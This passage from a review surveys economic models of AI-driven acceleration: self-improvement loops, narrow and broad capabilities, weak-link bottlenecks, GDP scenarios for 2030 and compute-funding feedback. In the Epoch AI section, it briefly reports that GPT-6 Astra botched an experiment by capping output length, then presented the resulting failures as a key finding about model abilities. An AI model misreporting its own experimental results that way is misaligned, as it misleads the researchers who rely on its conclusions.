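A fixed delay also prevents growth from becoming infinite by a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models progress as a series of trips around the loop, each of which takes some time. If every trip takes at least a month, for example, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If $A$ starts at 1 and each trip adds $A^{1.2}$ to it, the first four trips multiply $A$ by about 2, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6.

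$A$ could reach infinity only if infinitely many trips around the loop fit into a finite time, as they would if each took half as long as the one before. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that labs could shorten the loop indefinitely. In this model, a strong loop therefore normally produces faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity, but such growth is a rare special case in the usual continuous equations.

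Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a related limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. In the model, useful research effort is limited by either research labour and equipment or the tools for dividing and coordinating the work, whichever is scarcer.

If those tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on $r$ still applies. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. An $r$ above one would no longer guarantee an explosion, although an $r$ below one would still rule out an explosion from the loop alone.

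Researchers have barely studied how fast tools for coordinating AI agents improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to find the team size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

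## When only some capabilities or algorithms improve

The equations for the core loop represent capabilities as one number, so anything that makes AI a better researcher also makes it more useful to everyone else. But a model could become very good at speeding up training code without getting better at managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split $C$ into narrow capabilities, $C_1$, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, $C_2$, which raise economic output.

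### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only narrow capabilities feed back into research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in $A$ is therefore the same as before, with $C_1$ in place of $C$:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1.$$

$C_2$ does not appear in the condition, so if the condition holds, algorithmic progress accelerates even if broad capabilities stop improving. The economy could keep growing at its usual pace while labs found new algorithms faster and faster.

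For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum must still exceed one after adding their superelasticity:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\ln \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\ln A} > 1.$$

The superelasticity is negative when each further 1% improvement in algorithms improves broad capabilities less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but not at other practical work, because good training data for that work are scarce.

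Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Once $A$ has risen 100-fold, it is growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start, so researchers at the lab would see an acceleration. But $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$ has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, so broad capabilities are growing at only 63% of their starting rate, and most of the lab's customers would see a slowdown.

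In practice, the boundary is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. It would then affect the economy, but very unevenly.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably also help more with some algorithms than with others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two components, whose efficiencies are $A_1$ and $A_2$, and assume that AI helps to improve only $A_2$. If the process needs both components and their compute costs add up, then

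$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Suppose two components each account for half of a total cost of 100. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55. Even if AI made that component free, the total would still be 50, the cost of the other component, so overall efficiency can at most double.

| Efficiency gain in the component AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency ($A$) | Elasticity of $A$ to $A_2$ |
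|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 55% | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 100 times | 50.5% | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 2 | 0 |

The elasticity in the last column is the improved component's share of the total cost. As the component gets cheaper, less can be saved by improving it further.

The feedback loop now runs from $A_2$ to $A$, then to capabilities, and back to improvements in $A_2$. Let $w$ be the improved component's share of the total cost. With $A_1$ fixed, overall efficiency accelerates only if

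$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A}_2,A_2} + w\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A}_2,C} - (1-w) > 1.$$

The falling cost share shrinks the middle term, because gains in $A_2$ now do less to make the AI researchers better. It also makes the last term more negative. That term arises because each 1% rise in $A_2$ reduces $w$ by $(1-w)$%, and the term approaches −1 as $A_2$ pulls ahead.

The result can be a temporary spurt. Suppose the component that AI improves starts out at 90% of the cost, the direct path ($\varepsilon_{\dot{A}_2,A_2}$) is 0.5, and $\varepsilon_{\dot{A}_2,C}$ times $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 1.5. The three terms are then 0.5, 1.35 and −0.1, which add up to 1.75. This is above the threshold of one, so growth in overall efficiency accelerates. The growth rate peaks at about 2.2 times its starting level, when $A$ has risen fourfold and the component's share of the cost has fallen to 60%.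 Growth is back to its starting rate by the time $A$ has risen 7.7-fold, and it then dwindles as $A$ approaches a limit of ten times its starting level. Early in the spurt, an observer who looked only at the growth rate of $A$ couldn't tell it from the start of an explosion.

A component can also have a limit on how much it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, they can become at most twice as efficient. If a component with that limit accounted for half of the total cost, perfecting it would reduce the total by only a quarter. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

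After a spurt, people would still be improving the other component, so overall efficiency could keep rising at roughly the pace of their improvements. If AI learned to improve that component too, progress could speed up again.

### How uneven AI is at research

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as in making inference more efficient or getting better results from an already trained model. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Results in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models, partly fit this expectation. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

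OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a more direct test by estimating how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate between August and mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

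So agents' abilities are indeed uneven, but the low figure is for inference, where Cunningham and colleagues expected large gains. That figure could still be compatible with their expectation, because a success rate counts finished tasks, not how much they improve an algorithm. An agent that fails three times out of four might still make inference much cheaper if the lab can run it many times and keep only the code that works. By contrast, monitoring a training run saves researchers' time but doesn't directly improve any algorithm. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

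Agents also got better at longer tasks, though long tasks aren't necessarily open-ended. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so better delegation could explain some of the gain.

Epoch AI has tested how well models do open-ended work by giving them tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than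 on tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated lab that made such mistakes could run many experiments and draw the wrong conclusions from them.

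An AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since the remaining items may be the hardest. All of the outputs would have needed revision if an employee had submitted them. Broad capabilities could improve for some time with little visible effect on output, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. When a model meets the whole standard, the effect can be abrupt. Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making, a task it dropped from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

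Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead on a single measure of $C$ and still fall short of the employee standard on this work.

Epoch AI's results support the distinction between clearly defined and open-ended tasks, but it doesn't exactly match the one between $C_1$ and $C_2$. AI research includes open-ended work, such as choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. If labs can't improve algorithms without such work, poor judgement weakens both the core loop and the effect on the economy, and neither accelerates. Narrow capabilities can accelerate on their own only if labs can make substantial progress through well-defined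 work alone.

There is some evidence that progress can accelerate in only some capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's recent progress on clearly defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. A narrow acceleration would produce this pattern, but the early stages of a broad one might too, because clear tasks are the easiest to measure.

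### How narrow gains could spread

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, but they allow that the first could lead to the second. An AI system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. That could remove the shortage of training data, which was the main reason to expect a negative superelasticity.

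The effect could be sudden. In the example above, algorithms were growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities were growing at 63% of their starting rate. If a new algorithm restored $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$ to its original value, broad capabilities would also grow 2.5 times as fast as at the start once labs had trained models with it. So even if better algorithms had done little for the economy for a long time, that would not be good evidence that they never would.

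The crux is whether AI systems with narrow abilities could find such an algorithm. One reason to think they could is that learning efficiency is fairly easy to measure, by counting how many examples a model needs to reach a given score. But a method that works on small tests might fail in large models or unfamiliar settings, and finding out would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that agents may remain less effective at making such breakthroughs than at making concrete improvements to benchmark scores.

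Recent evidence suggests that any such weakness may not last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers still complain about agents' judgement. The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training is one of the areas where ideas are expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of how well human researchers and Claude models make decisions about AI research. Models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

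### Telling a narrow acceleration from a broad one

One test would be to give successive models the same open-ended tasks, grade their work by the same human standard, and compare the results with their benchmark scores. If progress on benchmarks became twice as fast but progress on the open-ended tasks did not, the acceleration would be narrow. Epoch AI's October and November rounds could begin such a series, but two rounds a month apart are too few to establish a trend.

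Separate indices for different kinds of work would also help. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Many answers in both fields are easy to check, so a gap between them reveals little about broad capabilities. An index of open-ended work would be a better guide to those.

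Data requirements could give an earlier sign of spillover. If labs needed fewer and fewer expert examples to teach a model an unfamiliar job, better algorithms would be overcoming the shortage of data. If every new job still needed a large custom set of examples, broad progress would depend on how fast labs could produce them.

To identify a growth spurt, outsiders would need to know each component's share of the training cost and how much AI has helped to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which types of algorithms benefit most from AI-assisted research. If most of the gains came from components that already made up a small and shrinking share of the cost, the spurt would be nearly over, even if AI was still improving them at record speed.

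## How capabilities raise economic output

Capabilities raise output by letting AI do work that only people could do before. In the third production function, output therefore depends on human labour, ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, and AI labour. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, use this version:

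$$Y = \left[\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\, y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad y_i = p_i H_i + q_i M_i.$$

Each $i$ is a piece of work, such as reviewing one contract, and $y_i$ is how much of it gets done. $H_i$ and $M_i$ are the people and machines assigned to it, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are their productivities. An AI system that works alone counts as a machine. The weight $\omega_i$ is the work's share of total spending before AI.

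Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Tasks are complements because, for example, cheap contract reviews can't make up for a shortage of nurses. The elasticity of substitution between tasks ($\sigma$) is 0.5.

### More tasks or more work per task

A better model can take on new tasks, or it can get more done on the tasks AI already does. Korinek and colleagues measure these effects separately. Let $f$ be the share of human work that AI can affect, weighted by pay, and $u$ the share of that work for which people actually use it. Let $a$ be the logarithm of the productivity gain where they do. Since labour earns about 60% of income, general productivity rises by roughly

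$$\Delta \ln Z \approx 0.6 \times f \times u \times a.$$

If AI can affect 30% of human work, people use it for 40% of that work, and it makes them 57% more productive when they use it ($a = 0.45$), general productivity rises by about 3%.

In this approximation, doubling the gain per task has the same effect as doubling the number of tasks, but this is no longer true when the gains are large. In the full model, even infinitely productive AI on the same 12% of human work would raise general productivity by only 16%, because all the other work would take as much effort as before. Extending the original 57% gain to all cognitive work, which employs 62% of US workers, would raise it slightly more, by 17%.

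GDP rises more than general productivity does because firms buy more machines to do the automated work. In the scenario these numbers come from, GDP ends up 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, and more than half of that gain comes from a larger capital stock.

### GDP or revenue

The elasticity of output with respect to capabilities, $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$, depends heavily on whether $Y$ is GDP or one AI company's revenue. Suppose a law firm starts paying an AI company $1 million a year. The AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, but the payment is a cost to the law firm, so national accountants subtract it when they calculate GDP. GDP rises only if the law firm, or the lawyers it no longer needs, produce something extra. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) points out that most AI production is an intermediate good of this kind.

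A company can also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival. A slightly better model might double its maker's sales while leaving GDP almost unchanged.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute grew from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year, while GDP growth stayed moderate. These figures include the compute that labs use for their own research, so they don't measure revenue. But they show how quickly the AI industry can grow while it is still less than 1% of the economy.

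If competition pushes down the price of AI, customers may gain far more than they pay, and GDP could rise while AI companies earn little. Revenue is more relevant to how much compute a company can afford, while GDP is more relevant to how much AI changes the economy.

### Why output follows the slowest tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents the best-developed case for a small effect on GDP. It examines how much automation contributed to past growth, using official statistics on output, capital and labour for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries over shorter periods.

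Because no official statistics record which tasks machines do, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

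Combining these estimates with the official data, and assuming that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth in general productivity is then

$$g_Z = \text{baseline growth} + \text{capital's share of income} \times \text{machines' advantage}.$$

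Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. With an average capital share of 35%, the equation gives $-0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6$, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all productivity growth came from machines getting better.

Growth also depended on machines taking over tasks from people. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machine work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements would then have added almost nothing. They call the remaining human tasks weak links because output can't grow much faster than those tasks do.

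Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is some direct evidence that computing is a poor substitute for other inputs.

For the same reason, infinitely productive software would add little to GDP. The tasks done by software make up about 2% of GDP. Making software infinitely productive at them would raise GDP by about 2% if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. Even infinitely productive AI in all cognitive jobs, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%.

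That last figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it is based on the displaced workers staying idle. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same equations would give a gain of about 48%, which is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

### Slow growth, then perhaps an explosion

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines lead firms to automate more tasks. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

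Another simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

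The historical estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and there is no longer evidence that automation drove growth. The projections are also preliminary. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19% instead of 13%.

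### Could research remove the weak links?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) responds to the January draft, in whose model new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey argues that real researchers would have strong financial reasons to work on whichever tasks were limiting production. A hospital chain with nearly free software but scarce nurses, for example, would pay a great deal for a machine that could do some of the nursing.

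This is a real omission, but firms have always had such incentives. The historical automation rate of 1.7% already reflects whatever research they directed at their bottlenecks. Directed research would change the projections only if AI made it much more effective than it used to be, for example by helping engineers design better robots.

Coey also objects that the model combines all ideas into one stock, so AI can't improve itself separately from the rest of technology. In the model, research speeds up only when greater output funds more of it, so the model leaves out the core loop of AI improving itself. Coey suggests that AI could also change the research function itself by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries or choose better experiments.

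Adding the core loop, in which AI improves itself, could bring automation forward by decades, but it would not remove the weak links, the tasks that limit total output. If self-improvement only made AI better at cognitive work, output would still approach the ceiling set by physical and personal work. Raising output past that ceiling would require the loop to lead to machines that can do this work too.

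Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. In the model, however, a digital worker is a machine that is productive at many human tasks, so its effect still depends on how many tasks it can do. Another of Coey's suggestions is to let machines make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. For example, a nurse with a good AI assistant might care for more patients, which would ease the bottleneck without automating the job.

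*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity of substitution will matter much less once the weak links are no longer human labour. It predicts that robots will match typical people at general work by around 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. According to the essay, a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13% a year by 2040 in its fastest case.

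This forecast depends on robots, because most work in many industries was never cognitive. The essay bases it partly on METR's time horizons, but those measure software tasks, and progress on them may not carry over to rewiring a house or comforting a patient with dementia. Even in the essay's forecast, other shortages, such as energy, would limit growth after 2030. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon machines will remove bottlenecks than about how bottlenecks work.

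### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues assume three different paths for AI and calculate what each would do to the economy, rather than forecasting when AI will reach each task. All three paths start from the same estimates for mid-2026: AI could affect 14% of human work, and people used it for about 10% of that.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
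| Human work AI can affect ($f$) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI ($u$) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI ($f \times u$) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
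| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, labour's share of income 60% and unemployment 3.8%. In the extreme scenario, total wages are about the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

The scenarios differ so much because $f$, $u$ and $a$ multiply together. Each is between 2.5 and 3 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so their product is 20 times as high.

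Output also depends on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% higher than without AI if the capital stock responds weakly to higher returns, and 43% higher if firms can get unlimited capital at a constant cost. Korinek and colleagues chose a value between these extremes, partly because companies can build data centres within a year or two and raise money for them around the world.

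Faster research contributes little. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research speeds up only in line with GDP and extra ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is probably too low. The model includes gains from AI improving itself only through the assumed values of $f$ and $a$, so it can estimate how an acceleration in capabilities would affect GDP but can't predict whether one will happen. It also leaves out robots, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

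### Is double-digit growth likely?

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. By contrast, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline, although they expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively. They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

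Moll and Imas recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years, which would already be remarkable. At 16.6%, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They suspect that many people who predict double-digit growth have not considered what it would mean for income levels.

The extreme scenario reaches almost exactly that higher rate. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, and a logarithmic rate of 15.4% equals ordinary percentage growth of 16.6%. If growth continued at that rate through 2030, Moll and Imas would lose their bet.

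The argument from levels counts more against a long boom than a short one. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is only 40% higher than in mid-2026. To make people ten times as rich, the same growth rate would have to last for 15 years, and the model suggests that cognitive automation alone couldn't sustain it. If AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, everyone it displaced found other work, and capital was unlimited, GDP would be about seven times what it would have been without AI. Adding 15 years of ordinary 2% growth brings the total to about 9.5 times today's level, just short of tenfold. A boom that long would also need robots or much faster scientific progress.

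Moll and Imas acknowledge that even a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. They argue that it would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held:

- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap;
- there are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value;
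- technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The extreme scenario suggests that a short burst of double-digit growth needs less than this. That scenario involves no automation of physical work and barely changes the stock of ideas, although achieving its assumed gains per task might require self-improving AI. Other models also produce high growth from partial automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

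The extreme scenario requires the share of human work done with AI to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% three and a half years later, a roughly 21-fold increase. New technologies have usually spread much more slowly, even when they worked well. This is the best reason to think Moll and Imas are right about the next few years. They also point out that Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in the extreme scenario, but that is weak evidence because Korinek and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover a wide range of opinions.

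### What the economy shows so far

Direct evidence is scarce. Most executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they had seen no effects, which is roughly what the model would predict even if the extreme scenario were coming. With the estimates for mid-2026, the formula for general productivity gives a total gain of 0.25% to 0.4%, less than half of what the US economy normally gains in a year.

The gain per task is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35% to 57%, based on trials and on firms that use AI heavily. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude implies Claude makes them nearly five times as productive. But that estimate covers tasks people chose to give Claude, which are probably the ones where it helps most.

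Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure the output of AI itself. They estimated computing capacity from the electricity that US data centres use and the types of chips in them, then valued it at the hourly price of renting those chips. To adjust for quality, they tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance. After allowing for longer answers, the price of a given amount of AI work fell by about 94% a year, so a dollar bought 16 times as much each year. For training, they used Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples annually.

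By this measure, AI production grew more than twentyfold in both 2024 and 2025. This figure is much less certain than the growth in spending, because Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that companies split their compute evenly between research and serving customers, and that better benchmark scores translate into economic value. If customers have little use for the extra performance, the true increase in value was far smaller.

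Still, GDP barely responded to an enormous increase in AI work. This fits the weak-link model, in which more AI work adds little once the tasks that use AI have plenty of it. It also fits slow adoption, which would leave large gains for later. The data can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

GDP also leaves out some of AI's benefits and costs, or counts them in the wrong place. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes huge investments in data centres, while understating how much AI raises productivity elsewhere. Companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense instead of an investment. GDP also leaves out most of the value of AI that people use at home, such as free help with a tax form.

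GDP may therefore be a poor early warning of rapid growth. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the divergence in GDP comes after 2027. The share of work that people do with AI should distinguish the scenarios sooner, since it has to double about every ten months to reach the extreme scenario and about every 28 months to reach the modest one.

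## How output pays for more compute, data and research

Chips, data and researchers cost money, so AI can speed up its own improvement by raising output. The resulting economic loops could make progress accelerate even when the core loop between algorithms and capabilities is too weak to do so alone.

Output ($Y$) can again be either GDP or one lab's revenue. A single lab can buy more chips without raising their price much, but when every lab buys more at once, chips, electricity and loans can become more expensive. The loop may therefore be weaker for the industry than for a single lab.

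### Adding money to the condition

Money can buy training compute ($T$), data ($D$), experimental compute ($E$) and inference compute for research ($K$). Cunningham and colleagues assume that all four accumulate in proportion to output, while the number of human researchers stays fixed. During steady growth, each of them then grows as fast as output:

$$g_T = g_D = g_E = g_K = g_Y.$$

The remaining growth rates depend on each other. Output grows because capabilities do:

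$$g_Y = \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,g_C.$$

Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through the compute and data that output pays for:

$$g_C = \varepsilon_{C,A}\,g_A + (\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{C,D})\,g_Y.$$

For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, $\dot{A}$ has to grow as fast as $A$, which requires

$$\beta\,g_A = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,g_C + (\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},K})\,g_Y.$$

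Here $\beta$ is again $1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Substituting for $g_A$ and $g_Y$ in the equation for capabilities, and then dividing by $g_C$, leaves three terms that must add up to one for growth to stay steady. If they add up to more than one, growth in capabilities pays back more growth than it started with, and progress accelerates:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{\beta}}_{\text{core loop}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})}_{\text{training compute and data}} + \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K})}{\beta}}_{\text{research compute}} > 1.$$

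This form applies when $\beta$ is positive and the term for training compute and data is below one. Otherwise, a single loop is enough for acceleration.

The condition needs five elasticities that do not appear in the condition for the core loop:

| Elasticity | Percentage change it measures |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ | Output, when capabilities rise by 1% |
| $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ | Capabilities, when training compute rises by 1% |
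| $\varepsilon_{C,D}$ | Capabilities, when data rise by 1% |
| $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}$ | Algorithmic improvements, when experimental compute rises by 1% |
| $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}$ | Algorithmic improvements, when inference compute for research rises by 1% |

Both economic terms contain $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$, so they are zero if better AI doesn't raise output. Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.4, so progress would slow down without the economic terms. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ and $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ both 1, $\varepsilon_{C,D}$ 0.2, and the two research elasticities 0.3 and 0.1. If a 1% improvement in capabilities raises output by 0.1%, the three terms add up to 0.6. At 0.3% the sum is exactly 1, and at 0.4% it is 1.2, so progress accelerates even though the core loop is no stronger.

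### More chips without better algorithms

The loop through training compute doesn't need algorithms to improve at all. With $A$ and data fixed, more compute raises capabilities, which raises output, which pays for more compute. The amount of compute added each year is then

$$\dot{T} \propto T^{\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,T}}.$$

If the exponent is above one, compute and capabilities accelerate. Suppose a lab's revenue rises 2.3-fold each time it doubles its training compute. Each doubling needs twice as many new chips as the last, but the lab can afford to buy 2.3 times as many per year. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. If revenue rises only 1.5-fold with each doubling, the second and third doublings take 16 and 21 months.

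This loop could be especially important if new algorithms work only at large scales. In the extreme case described earlier, where $C = \min(A,T) \times T$, the core loop has no strength for a lab whose algorithms are ahead of its compute. But $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ is then 2, so progress accelerates if 1% better capabilities raise output by more than 0.5%. Once compute catches up with algorithms, $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ falls to 1.

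Recent growth rates give a rough idea of the loop's strength for AI labs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010 and labs' revenue by a factor of about 3 a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. Dividing the logarithm of 3 by the logarithm of 13.5, the midpoint of that range, gives 0.42, which is well below the threshold of one. This means 1% more effective compute goes with about 0.4% more revenue.

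But revenue also pays for research compute. If the returns to research are 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, this spending adds about 0.28, for a total of 0.7. The core loop would then need a strength of only 0.3 for a lab's progress to accelerate.

These figures are very uncertain. Some revenue growth comes from customers adopting AI they could already have used, which makes the loop look stronger than it is. There is also little public data on training compute since 2024. If training compute only doubled each year while revenue tripled, the figure of 0.42 would rise to 0.61.

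The same loop is far weaker for the economy as a whole. Compute alone could accelerate progress only if each doubling of effective compute more than doubled GDP, but effective compute has doubled many times with barely any visible effect on GDP.

### Why automation turns output into research

Designing better chips is another way to get more from each dollar, but Cunningham and colleagues leave it out. Davidson and colleagues' model includes software ($A$), chip quality ($Q$), general productivity ($Z$) and output ($Y$), but has no separate function for capabilities. In this model, better software directly increases the AI labour that each chip provides, so a shortage of training compute or data can't interrupt the loop.

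When people do all the research, higher GDP does little to speed it up. A richer country can pay its researchers more or hire people away from other jobs, but doubling GDP doesn't double the population. Once AI does some of the research, doubling GDP can double the number of machines doing it, and those machines can raise output again.

If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, AI labour ($N$) grows through better software, better chips and more money:

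$$g_N = g_A + g_Q + g_Y.$$

Let $f_A$, $f_Q$ and $f_Z$ be the shares of research tasks that AI does in software, chips and the rest of the economy, and let $r_A$, $r_Q$ and $r_Z$ be the returns to research in those fields. With Cobb–Douglas functions and a fixed number of people, 1% more AI labour raises research effort in software by $f_A$%, which eventually raises $A$ by $r_A f_A$%. The same reasoning applies to the other fields:

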